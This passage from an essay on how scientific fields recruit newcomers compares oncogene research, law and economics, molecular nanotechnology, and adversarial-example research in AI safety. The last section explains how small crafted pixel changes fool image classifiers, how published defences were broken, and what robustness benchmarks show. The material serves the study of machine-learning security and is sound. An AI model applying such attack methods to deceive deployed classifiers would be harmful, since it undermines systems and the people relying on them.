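These laboratories adopted what Fujimura calls a *standardized package*, a theory joined to a set of routine techniques. The techniques, those of *recombinant DNA*, let a biologist cut out a gene, copy it in bacteria, read its sequence and insert it into other cells. Molecular biologists first combined DNA from a bacterium and a more complex organism in 1973. By 1977 they could copy and sequence such genes, but only specialists could do it efficiently.

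Over the next few years they turned this craft into instructions and products. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes in 1982. Companies sold enzymes that cut DNA and, from 1981, a machine that made short pieces of DNA to order. Walter Gilbert, who had helped to invent a method of sequencing, had a student with no experience try it. The student took seven months to sequence about 1,000 units of DNA, then sequenced over three times as many in the next six, which completed the molecule. By 1986 machines were doing much of this work.

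Cancer researchers could order the standard parts by post and keep their own cells and animals, whereas researchers who joined the phage treaty had given up their own viruses to share a standard. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its *probes* (pieces of DNA that find and mark a particular gene) that a technician worked full-time sending them out. The laboratory eventually handed its stocks to a non-profit collection, which charged only for upkeep and shipping.

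The techniques would work on almost any gene, and a newcomer could use the theory to choose which ones to examine and to interpret the result. A researcher described the routine to Fujimura: identify a protein involved in making cells cancerous, clone its gene, then sequence it. "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information," the researcher said.

People joined for different reasons:

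| Who joined | What oncogenes offered them |
|---|---|
| Tumour virologists | A link to human cancer, after critics had attacked their federal programme for lacking one and the National Cancer Institute had broken it up in 1980 |
| Molecular biologists | A way into a well-funded medical problem in which they had played little part |
| The National Cancer Institute | Something to show Congress for almost $1 billion spent on virus research |
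| Graduate students | Clear experiments, quick papers and skills that universities and companies wanted |
| Companies | The hope of tests and drugs, and immediate sales of materials to laboratories |

A virologist and a radiation researcher could use each other's results if they agreed that the same genes were worth examining with the same techniques, even if they disagreed about what causes most cancers. Fujimura points out that it would have been slow and expensive for recruiters to negotiate a separate joint project with each specialty instead.

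The founders also recruited deliberately. In a 1983 review, Bishop proposed experiments linking oncogenes to medical genetics, epidemiology, evolution and normal growth. In 1984 oncogene researchers began holding an annual national meeting. Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that members of Congress fell asleep if he explained molecular genetics, so he pointed at one of them and said he and that member both carried genes believed to cause cancer. But newcomers could join without being able to judge the evidence. One listener at a promotional talk at a cell biology conference said most of the audience was awed and could not evaluate the difficulties in the data.

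### How far the agenda changed

According to Fujimura, the NIH spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 projects in 1987. These figures probably exaggerate the growth, because the NIH introduced the category only in 1983 and scientists had an incentive to use a fashionable word in their applications. NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research is a better guide, since that series starts earlier. It rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, a more than sixfold increase after adjusting for inflation.

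Institutions changed too. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's oldest and largest cancer centre, shifted from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, who replaced its leaders with molecular biologists. One textbook provides a small piece of evidence that teaching also changed. The main difference between the 1987 and 1992 editions of *The Basic Science of Oncology*, which Twentyman (1993) considered essential for newcomers to the field in a review, was more molecular biology, including a new chapter on genetic analysis. The evidence on publications is weaker because it comes from the founder of a supply company, who counted four or five articles on oncogenes a week in *Nature* in 1984 and was selling materials to the people who wrote them.

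Fujimura argues that by 1984 the field had become a *bandwagon*, which people joined mainly because so many others had. Funding had created jobs and courses, these had attracted students, and the students' results had justified more funding.

### What the bandwagon crowded out

A senior scientist told Fujimura that new professors need data quickly to win their first grant, so they avoid fundamental problems and add a little to a "well-plowed field". He thought this made their science too superficial. Many of the newer researchers she studied chose oncogenes to advance their careers, whether or not the work would help to cure cancer. A review of *Crafting Science*, her 1996 book on the subject, calls it "bloodless" because it leaves out patients and contains no moral judgment about how some kinds of cancer research become priorities.

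The clearest sign that other research suffered is that the National Cancer Institute cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in the six years to 1983. DeVita said the cuts were made on scientific grounds. Oncogene research can't have caused most of them, because the NIH was still spending very little under that heading in 1983. The wider move towards molecular biology may have contributed. DeVita also said that some other work would have to be cut if oncogene research expanded within a flat budget.

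The harm to rival ideas is harder to measure. *Is systems biology a promising approach to resolve controversies in cancer research?* (2012) argues that the mainstream mostly disregarded an older view of cancer as a disorder of tissues, like embryonic development gone wrong. One experiment gives this view some support. David Dolberg and Mina Bissell injected Rous's virus into four-day-old chick embryos. The virus spread and its *src* gene was active, yet no tumours formed. The same virus caused tumours in newly hatched chicks, and the infected embryonic cells became cancerous once grown outside the embryo. An active oncogene is evidently not always enough to cause cancer, because the surrounding tissue can suppress its effect. But the mutation theory goes back to 1914, so the neglect of tissues began long before the bandwagon.

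Biologists later stopped treating oncogenes as the whole explanation of cancer and added *tumour suppressor genes*, which normally restrain growth. *Exploring the Genetic Orchestra of Cancer* (2025) traces the idea of these genes to Alfred Knudson's work in the 1970s on a childhood eye cancer. Children who inherit one faulty copy of the gene *RB1* develop tumours only if the second copy also fails, whereas a single altered copy of an oncogene can be enough to drive growth. Researchers isolated *RB1* in 1986 with recombinant DNA techniques, so people trained on oncogenes already had the skills to work on tumour suppressor genes.

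Several oncogenes have led to successful drugs, according to Vogt (2026) in *Cancer Genes*, but the "magic bullet" against all cancers never arrived. Imatinib, approved in 2001, turned one form of leukaemia into a disease that most patients can live with for many years. Progress was much slower for the *RAS* genes, the family that includes the bladder tumour's oncogene. The first drug aimed directly at a RAS protein reached patients in 2021. Vogt thinks the field is now at a turning point and needs a more comprehensive approach.

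Entry and redirection clearly took place. Carry-over did too, though it affected treatment decades after it affected research. Retention is uncertain because nobody appears to have tracked individual newcomers. Growing budgets and new posts gave them reasons to stay, but the same cheap tools would have made it easy to leave. A student who had moved from immunology to studying an oncogene told Fujimura that "you can always change later" if the work proved insignificant.

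### Leaders and recruiting grounds

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross give more weight to people and institutions. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, draw on research into political movements and use failed cases as well as successful ones, an advantage over Mullins's account of the phage group. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out their four propositions:

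1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to key resources, such as jobs and funding.
3. It does better the more places it has in which to recruit, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
4. Its members must present their ideas in terms that match the concerns of the people they hope to recruit.

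Understanding Society objects that this is mostly a list of favourable conditions and says little about how each one works. Fujimura's study explains the mechanisms in detail but covers only one success. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel said that case studies alone reveal little about the wider forces behind movements. He thought the obvious users of the theory would be academics who want to change the direction of their field, and warned them that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient".

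The two accounts agree about money and persuasion but predict different outcomes in some cases. Suppose an unknown group with no famous supporters or graduate students develops a cheap, reliable technique and a theory about where to use it. Fujimura's account implies that the technique will spread anyway, because other laboratories can order the parts and get results. Frickel and Gross's theory implies that it will probably stall. Now suppose that eminent professors with money and departments promote an important question that nobody has a routine way to study. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to grow. Fujimura's account implies that other scientists would agree the question matters but continue with experiments they could finish.

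Oncogenes are a poor test of Fujimura's account, because the field had famous leaders, government money and standard tools all at once. Bishop and Varmus had high status by 1982, when they won the Lasker Prize, but they won it for their oncogene discovery. Delbrück's work on *Phycomyces* is a better test. He had fame and summer workshops but a slow organism, and the field stayed small, which favours Fujimura's account. The virus programme that preceded oncogenes fits her account less well. It had routine methods, a large budget and a ready supply of do-able experiments, but it lost its support because the results seemed to have little to do with human cancer.

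## Offering insiders a first paper, in law and economics but not in nanotechnology

Oncogene researchers had so many advantages at once that no one can tell which advantages attracted newcomers. Two other young fields differed more sharply in the work they offered newcomers. Law and economics needed law professors, who could learn a few economic ideas and publish something new within weeks. Molecular nanotechnology needed chemists, but a chemist who admired the idea had no obvious first paper to write. By 1990 many leading American law schools had a law and economics programme. Molecular nanotechnology remained tiny, although governments spent heavily on other research called "nanotechnology".

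### Easy papers for law professors

Law and economics uses economics to study legal rules, above all the incentives they create. In a hypothetical negligence case, a factory could spend $1,000 on a guard rail that would remove a 1% risk of a $200,000 injury. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000, which is more than the rail costs, so the factory is negligent by the economic definition if it leaves out the rail. It would not be negligent if the rail cost $3,000.

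Criminal penalties work the same way. If the police catch one thief in ten and a theft brings in $500, the fine must exceed $5,000 to make stealing unprofitable on average. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) points out that this reasoning was at odds with the sentencing theories of the mid-twentieth century, which stressed retribution or rehabilitation.

An intelligent lawyer can learn either argument in an afternoon, and in the early 1970s hardly anyone had applied them to most areas of law. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) quotes Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, who said that doing great work then was "just like knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". Baird's colleague Richard Posner would spend six weeks on family law and write a couple of articles arguing that everyone in it was completely wrong,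 and the specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. A major law review once accepted an article by Baird four days after he had the idea.

Baird joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". The point matters because, at 8% interest, a creditor who has to wait three years for a court to award $1,000 is getting the equivalent of about $794 today.

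According to Baird, Posner never got things exactly right, but people talked about the law differently afterwards. Even a mistaken article gave other professors something to answer. The newcomers borrowed a method from another discipline but kept their subject, their journals and their readers, much as computer vision researchers did when they switched to neural networks.

### A failed committee and a summer school

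Having many easy papers to write was not enough to make legal scholars and economists cooperate. Henry Manne, a law professor with a first degree in economics, persuaded their national associations to set up a joint committee in 1965. It achieved little, according to Gindis and Medema (2025) in *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law & Economics*. The economist George Stigler, a committee member, wondered why "a past tradition of indifference or slight mutual hostility" should end now.

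The committee completed one project. It asked an economist, Roland McKean, to examine the law on who pays when a defective product injures someone, and in 1969 it invited two economists and two law professors to Stanford to comment. One economist and one law professor were enthusiastic about using economics in law, and the other two were not. The committee had no money for a second meeting, Manne lost interest, and the associations let it lapse in 1975. Manne had concluded that law professors needed training before they could judge what economics offered them, and that he needed his own organisation with regular funding.

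In 1971 Henry Manne started a summer course in economics for law professors at the University of Rochester, and in 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. The center is now at George Mason University and still runs the course, which is aimed at people with little or no background in economics. The center's *Economics Institute for Law Professors* (2025) lists a first session called "Incentives Matter", at a hotel in the Utah mountains. A recent edition, the *Thirty-Fifth Economics Institute for Law Professors*, paid each participant $3,000 for finishing. By the time of the *Twenty-Eighth Economics Institute for Law Professors*, more than 640 law professors had attended, or about 23 per course.

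Nobody appears to have tracked how many of those 640 kept using economics. There is a better figure for a smaller programme, in which Manne used money from the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grant-maker, to pay for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 Olin fellows, 16 went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools, according to Steven Teles's history *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which Muehlhauser cites. That is a high rate for such a competitive career, though people with training in economics who wanted a law degree were promising candidates anyway. A law professor may teach for thirty years, so 16 of them can reach a great many students.

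In the early 1980s the Olin Foundation began funding programmes and centres at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools did not want to be left out, and Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. The National Institutes of Health spent more than twenty times as much on oncogene projects in 1987 alone. Law and economics was cheap to build because law professors need no laboratories and the universities already paid their salaries.

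Manne was also lucky in his timing. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema, 2026) argues from archives that he drove the spread of law and economics but would have failed without two circumstances he did not create. Law schools already wanted more social science in the curriculum, and the rival "law and society" movement, which applied sociology to law, had not established itself there.

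### Whether the seminars changed judges' minds

Manne opened a second course in 1976, for federal judges. It lasted two weeks, usually near a beach, and the centre paid the hotel bill and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, a leading centre-left economist, but the conservatives taught the more contentious topics. George Priest, a regular instructor, said that a "liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course.

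To measure how the course changed judges' decisions, Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after attending, using judges who attended at different times to allow for general trends. They could not simply compare judges who attended with those who did not, because the two groups differed to begin with. For the first decade or so, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so judges had limited control over which year they attended. The appeal courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course could not choose cases that suited their new views.

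| What the judges did | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Used economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations in the first years, and about half a standard deviation among early classes | The effect fades |
| Voted against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | In most versions of the analysis, votes had already begun to shift before the course |
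| Sent convicted defendants to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend could explain some of it |
| Voted in antitrust cases | Mostly no clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The change in agency votes is large and lasted longer than the change in vocabulary, but the earlier shift weakens the evidence because it suggests that some judges were already moving to the right when they signed up. In several reasonable variations of the analysis, that shift disappears and the effect remains, so the course probably did change votes, though perhaps by less than 16 points. Both the language and agency results also depend on giving more weight to courts and years with many cases. The prison result increased by 8 points for non-drug crimes but only about 4, which was not statistically significant, for drug crimes. A general move to the right would not easily explain this difference,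 but Friedman's lectures might, since they always began with the case for legalising drugs.

Ash and colleagues estimate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their most cautious estimate of its effect on economic cases, 5 points, by the 40% of appeal judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a total rise of 20. The 10% may be too high, because the 20-point rise seems to cover cases of all kinds, while the 5-point effect covers only economic ones.

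Judges were an unusual audience for a recruiter because few of them would ever write a research paper. Those trained by Manne picked up economic concepts but, if anything, used less statistical language than before. They were valuable to the field because federal appeals decisions bind later courts and are usually final, with fewer than 1% going on to the Supreme Court. A lawyer who has to persuade one of these judges has a reason to learn some economics, and a law school has a reason to teach it.

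### How much business money explains

*As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (Naidu and Ash, 2018) traces the field's origins to conservative foundations and organisers who wanted to promote free-market economics. Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of the judges' course, and the ideas it taught often favoured companies over regulators. Muehlhauser thinks the main reason for the rise of neoliberalism, the wider free-market movement, may be that its policies benefit big businesses and rich people, who can afford to promote them. He doubts that a field without such patrons could follow the same plan.

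Business funding did not guarantee success, however. In the same period, conservative donors also funded regional public-interest law firms, which did badly. Local businessmen supported the firms until free-market principles threatened a subsidy or regulation that their companies profited from. An internal report in 1980 advised the donors to rely less on business and to compete over ideas in the universities. Law and economics was already doing this, and most of its centres were founded after Posner and others had shown what a law professor could publish.

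The early law and economics articles probably depended less on donors than the judges' course and the dozen centres did. Without donors, the field would probably still have existed at Chicago and Yale but spread more slowly. Environmentalism grew fast in the 1960s and 1970s against the interests of many large companies, but it had hundreds of thousands of paying members, which no academic specialty can expect.

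All four links held in law and economics, though the evidence is weakest for retention. Carry-over was almost automatic because the first easy paper was already a small piece of the target agenda. The discipline's agenda changed permanently, and the new agenda has outlasted the founders' politics. In *Contemporary Law and Economics*, Chilton, Macey and Versteeg (2026) define the field by its use of social science, typically informed by economics, to study law, and they do not mention free markets. They also want to restore the field's relevance and defend it against a newer movement, law and political economy, so its dominance is no longer secure.

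### Machines that build with atoms

Eric Drexler proposed a technology that, if it worked, would be far more valuable than a better theory of bankruptcy. An *assembler* would be a molecular-scale machine that holds reactive molecules and brings them together at exactly the right place to build an object with every atom where the designer wants it. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. Drexler wanted to replace that random motion with conveyors and tiny arms, and he called this goal *molecular manufacturing*.

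In one of his designs, an arm adds carbon to a structure in three movements. It pushes a reactive carbon-bearing molecule into a strained double bond, twists it 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding it, and pulls to break the last. An arm a million times smaller than a factory robot's would have a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it could make a million movements in the time the robot makes one. A factory of such arms could in theory produce its own weight in goods very quickly, including more factories.

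Drexler published a scientific journal article on guiding chemical reactions mechanically in 1981, but most people learned of the idea from his popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003) summarises the book's promises that assemblers would build anything without pollution, open the solar system to colonists and bring something close to immortality. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned that self-copying machines could threaten all life. His detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, came six years later.

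A chemist inspired by *Engines of Creation* could not immediately start work on an assembler, because nobody had any of the parts. Drexler said that molecular manufacturing was a goal for systems engineering and that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve it, but most academic chemists work on uncoordinated projects. He suggested using molecules that assemble themselves to make simple machines in liquid, using those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then using that control to build better machines. For the first stage, he pointed to protein engineering, organic synthesis and other research already under way. People in those subjects could therefore contribute without changing their work or citing him.

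Some work in nanotechnology could be done on a computer. Ralph Merkle and others calculated how proposed tools and reactions should behave, and a theoretical chemist could have joined them. But researchers who simulate a reaction that no one can yet carry out don't get the quick, public correction that Luria got from experiments with bacteria, and sceptical chemists had little reason to accept such a simulation as a result.

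### Fingers, water and robot arms

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991. He later told Drexler that it was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". The book had brought one of the best-placed chemists in the world into the field, but he worked on carbon nanotubes, became a leading advocate of government funding, and decided that assemblers were impossible.

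In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley gave two reasons why an assembler could not work. To control a reaction, it would need to hold every atom near the reaction, and "fingers" made of atoms would be too fat to fit into so small a space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and stay attached. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and on 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between them.

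Drexler began by saying that assemblers, like enzymes, would not need fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, bring molecules together without gripping each atom. Smalley replied that an assembler that used enzymes would need water, and so could not make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If it did not use enzymes, he wrote, Drexler must have in mind an area of chemistry that nobody knows, and should explain it. Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents.

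Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. A machine would bring two molecules together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The atoms within each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, so the machine would not have to hold each atom separately. If a combination gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another.

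Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it usually won't be the one you want. Many atoms shift at once as molecules react, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot steer them all. An enzyme steers them by surrounding the molecules with a large, precisely shaped group of other atoms. Smalley had never seen a convincing reason to think that a bare mechanical arm could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

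Drexler was right that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley attacked. They also disagreed about how many reactions would work. Drexler had theory and calculations, Smalley had a chemist's experience, and only experiments could have settled the question. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine about technology and society, maintained that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since *Nanosystems*. That is weaker support than it sounds, because scientists seldom try to refute a design they expect nobody to build. Twenty years after the exchange, nobody had built an assembler.

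The letters also concerned funding and public fear. Smalley believed that talk of runaway machines threatened public support for nanotechnology. He had just read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying robots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought that false reassurance would lead to a worse public backlash.

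### Where the nanotechnology money went

President Bill Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that gave it a statutory basis. Muehlhauser dates its creation to 2003, but a Foresight Institute reference list includes an October 2000 magazine article titled "Crafting A National Nanotechnology Effort".

Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but the initiative defined it by size, as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). That range includes many molecules, thin films and fine powders, so much existing chemistry and materials science qualified. Myers found at the National Institutes of Health that scientists offered money for a topic mostly apply if they already work close to it. Under the initiative's definition, thousands of scientists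 could apply without changing what they studied. The initiative largely left out Drexler and his assemblers. By 2003 he complained that the word had come to label "diverse current activities", and he had given his own goal a new name.

The New Atlantis claimed that politicians in Washington still thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, when the industry had more modest aims, such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped to raise money for people who rejected it. Recruitment would have looked like a great success if judged only by budgets and by papers with "nano" in the title. Some of the new money surely drew scientists into new work at the nanoscale, but this benefited neighbouring subjects, and little of the money reached the target agenda. Few scientists entered molecular nanotechnology itself. A small group stayed, largely because philanthropists supported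 them, but their results hardly began to carry over into working machines.

### Bad manners or a bad idea

Muehlhauser compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine has given up on them, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people in the half-century since the 1960s, and most scientists are very sceptical of the practice. He sees the same two mistakes in both fields. Advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, which annoyed scientists who thought their own research deserved the attention. Advocates also spoke dismissively of the scientists nearest to their field, whom they most needed to recruit. These were chemists for nanotechnology and cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, for cryonics.

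The scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, changed a professional society's rules to keep them from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this cryonicist may be biased. He is also very uncertain of his whole explanation, and accepts that doubts about whether the dead can be revived or assemblers built may be enough to explain why so few scientists joined.

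Law and economics fits poorly with the part of his explanation that concerns manners. Posner told specialists in family law that everything they said was wrong, and Manne's committee reported that lawyers' opinions were full of "implicit and explicit errors of economic analysis". Many law professors resented this, but a young one could learn the method in a summer and use it to get tenure. Publicity need not prevent recruitment either. Schrödinger's popular book helped to bring people to phage research, where they could take a summer course, and *Engines of Creation* brought Smalley into nanotechnology.

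Infeasibility explains more than the publicists' offensiveness does, since a chemist who thinks assemblers are impossible will decline even a polite invitation. Yet a field can grow around a hope that is never realized, as long as the early steps produce results. Delbrück never found his new laws of physics, but his recruits could count phages in their first week. Chemists probably stayed away from molecular nanotechnology because no early step could show them whether the larger idea was sound. The lack of such a step is partly a consequence of infeasibility, because a goal far out of reach tends to leave beginners with nothing to test. The two failures Muehlhauser studied are not enough to separate the causes. A better comparison would be a field with sound claims, offensive publicists and nothing for a newcomer to do, but such a field may never have grown large enough for anyone to write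 its history.

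## What adversarial examples did for AI safety

Unlike chemists, who had no easy way into molecular nanotechnology, a machine learning student who read about adversarial examples could make one within days. Adversarial examples are the most direct test of the bridge argument because they are AI safety's best-known entry problem. The test is imperfect because researchers had been studying them since 2013 for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

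### How a small change fools a classifier

The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If the total, or score, is above zero, the classifier answers "3". If it is below zero, the answer is "7". Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

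ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With four pixels weighted 2, −1, 3 and −2 and an ε of 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out what happens in larger images. If the average absolute weight is m, the shift is ε × m × n, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

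Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose for simplicity that the classifier's weights are all either 0.05 or −0.05, and that it gives one image of a 3 a score of 4, or about 98% confidence.

| Change to the image | Shift in score | Confidence that it is a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% |
| Every pixel moves by 0.25, up or down at random | Typically about 0.35 either way | 97–99% |
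| Every pixel moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score | −9.8 | 0.3% |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The attacker's changes never cancel, so in a 784-pixel image they are √784, or 28, times as effective. In a colour photograph with 150,000 values, the ratio would be nearly 400. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern chosen to fool it.

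Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier that misread 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s. With an ε of 0.25, it misread 99% of them, although people can still read digits altered by that much. The panda photograph needed a much smaller change of 0.007 per value, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file records.

Deep neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly because designers build them to be easy to train. The same recipe fooled deep networks too, which supports the argument. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's behavior between an image and its altered version is made up of many separate linear pieces, rather than the single linear function the argument assumes. The argument is exact for the simple classifier but at best part of the explanation for deep networks.

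### Why it suited machine learning researchers

Goodfellow explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that before about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that nobody would have found another one interesting. Once neural networks began to match people on some standard tests, odd mistakes became puzzling. Carlini's example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* is a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading classifier recognised with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the classifier was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole.

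Newcomers already had the tools. The calculation that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors can also adjust an image's pixels to increase them. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told his audience. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes software that let researchers run an attack with a single command. They could use it on familiar datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They could also publish at the conferences they already attended, so their pivots were probably small, in Hill and colleagues' terms.

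Researchers could also score progress on the problem automatically. In principle, a person has to label each altered image, which is slow and expensive. Goodfellow avoided this by starting from a test image with a known label and limiting the change so tightly that the label must still be right. A computer can then count how many altered images a classifier gets right, which researchers call *robust accuracy*. Goodfellow compared this restricted version of the problem to the fruit fly in genetics, because it was clear, difficult and useful for basic research. He also warned that it was "not a current, applied security problem".

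Early results were encouraging. When Goodfellow and colleagues included altered digits in a network's training, its error on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first attempt, which gave researchers with no interest in attackers a reason to try the method. Later, stronger defences usually reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Thousands of papers

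Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. His guide for beginners (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000. By September 2025, when he stopped adding to the list, it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is an average of about 180 new papers a month. Waseda University has continued the list with a program trained to recognise similar papers, which found another 2,806 by 1 September 2026, or roughly 240 a month. Interest has clearly not collapsed, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because a program now selects the papers.

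The subject also reached the most prestigious conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counted over 400 papers in three years at the six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning. Defences were the main topic of about 74% of the papers at the machine learning venues, but only 40% of those at the vision venues. Machine learning researchers apparently preferred to work on defences because that gave them a score to improve.

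*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined a different collection, papers cited in surveys of AI security, and found that attacks have outnumbered defences since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. The two findings are compatible, since a conference can accept many defences that later surveys don't cite.

Many researchers therefore entered the subject, but these figures count papers, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the authors were new to it. Machine learning as a whole was also growing fast, and AI safety's recruiters were not responsible for all the growth. Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a flaw in how networks learn, and many later authors said they studied them for computer security. When OpenAI invited machine learning researchers in 2017, the subject already had its name, its standard attack and its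 software. The invitation may have brought in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, but they can't be distinguished from those who were coming anyway.

### Defences that did not hold

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Each supposedly worked even against an attacker who knew exactly how the classifier operated. The paper's attacks defeated six completely and a seventh partly.

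Two years later Carlini and three others chose thirteen newer defences and broke all of them, though he had expected to find that the field had improved. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), he gives researchers some credit, since all but three of the papers had made a serious attempt to break their own defence. But it worried him that the defences failed for the same reasons as before, even though many of their inventors had argued at length that they would not.

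Carlini blames incentives and a lack of training for the failed defences. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences do not publish negative results. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving fifty to a hundred new defences and had too few reviewers who could test them. People from machine learning also found it hard to think like an attacker. The phage group had to teach each newcomer in person, and its members criticised one another's drafts harshly before publication. Researchers could start work on adversarial examples without a summer course, so newcomers arrived much faster than the few experts could teach them what counts as proof. Carlini and his colleagues wrote some fifty pages of advice, but the accuracy of a later defence at a top security conference still fell from 92% to 5% when he changed one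 character in its test code.

### Whether anyone would attack this way

A defence against adversarial examples is of little use if no attacker would limit themselves to the changes it guards against. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that someone would have to attack with a change too small to notice, and found none. A vandal can knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it so that a driverless car misreads it, an example papers often mentioned. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past an automatic filter, because their viewers do not mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they do not need to stay close to an existing one.

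An attacker can also keep submitting unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, since every classifier makes some ordinary mistakes. Many defences made this easier by increasing the number of those mistakes. In one comparison, a defended classifier made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers altered at least 7.1% of the images it received.

For a recruiter, the most important admission by Goodfellow and his four co-authors is that his toy problem did not lead to the more widely useful solutions he had hoped for. The best solutions came from training directly against the changes the problem allowed, and they did not protect against others. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits by altering only the background and leaving the digit clearly visible. The defence got every image wrong. Absorption can begin this way, with researchers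 improving a score that no longer measures progress towards the original purpose.

Goodfellow still thought the small changes were worth studying as basic research, because they might show what is wrong with neural networks. That is a reasonable defence of the subject, but not of the many papers that claimed to make real systems secure. A recruiter could also accept this defence if people who study the toy problem learn something they can use elsewhere.

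### How far the scores have risen

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. In the three tests, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or up to 4 for ImageNet.

| Test | Defended models | Their average accuracy on ordinary images | Their average accuracy on altered images | Best undefended model on ordinary images |
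|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
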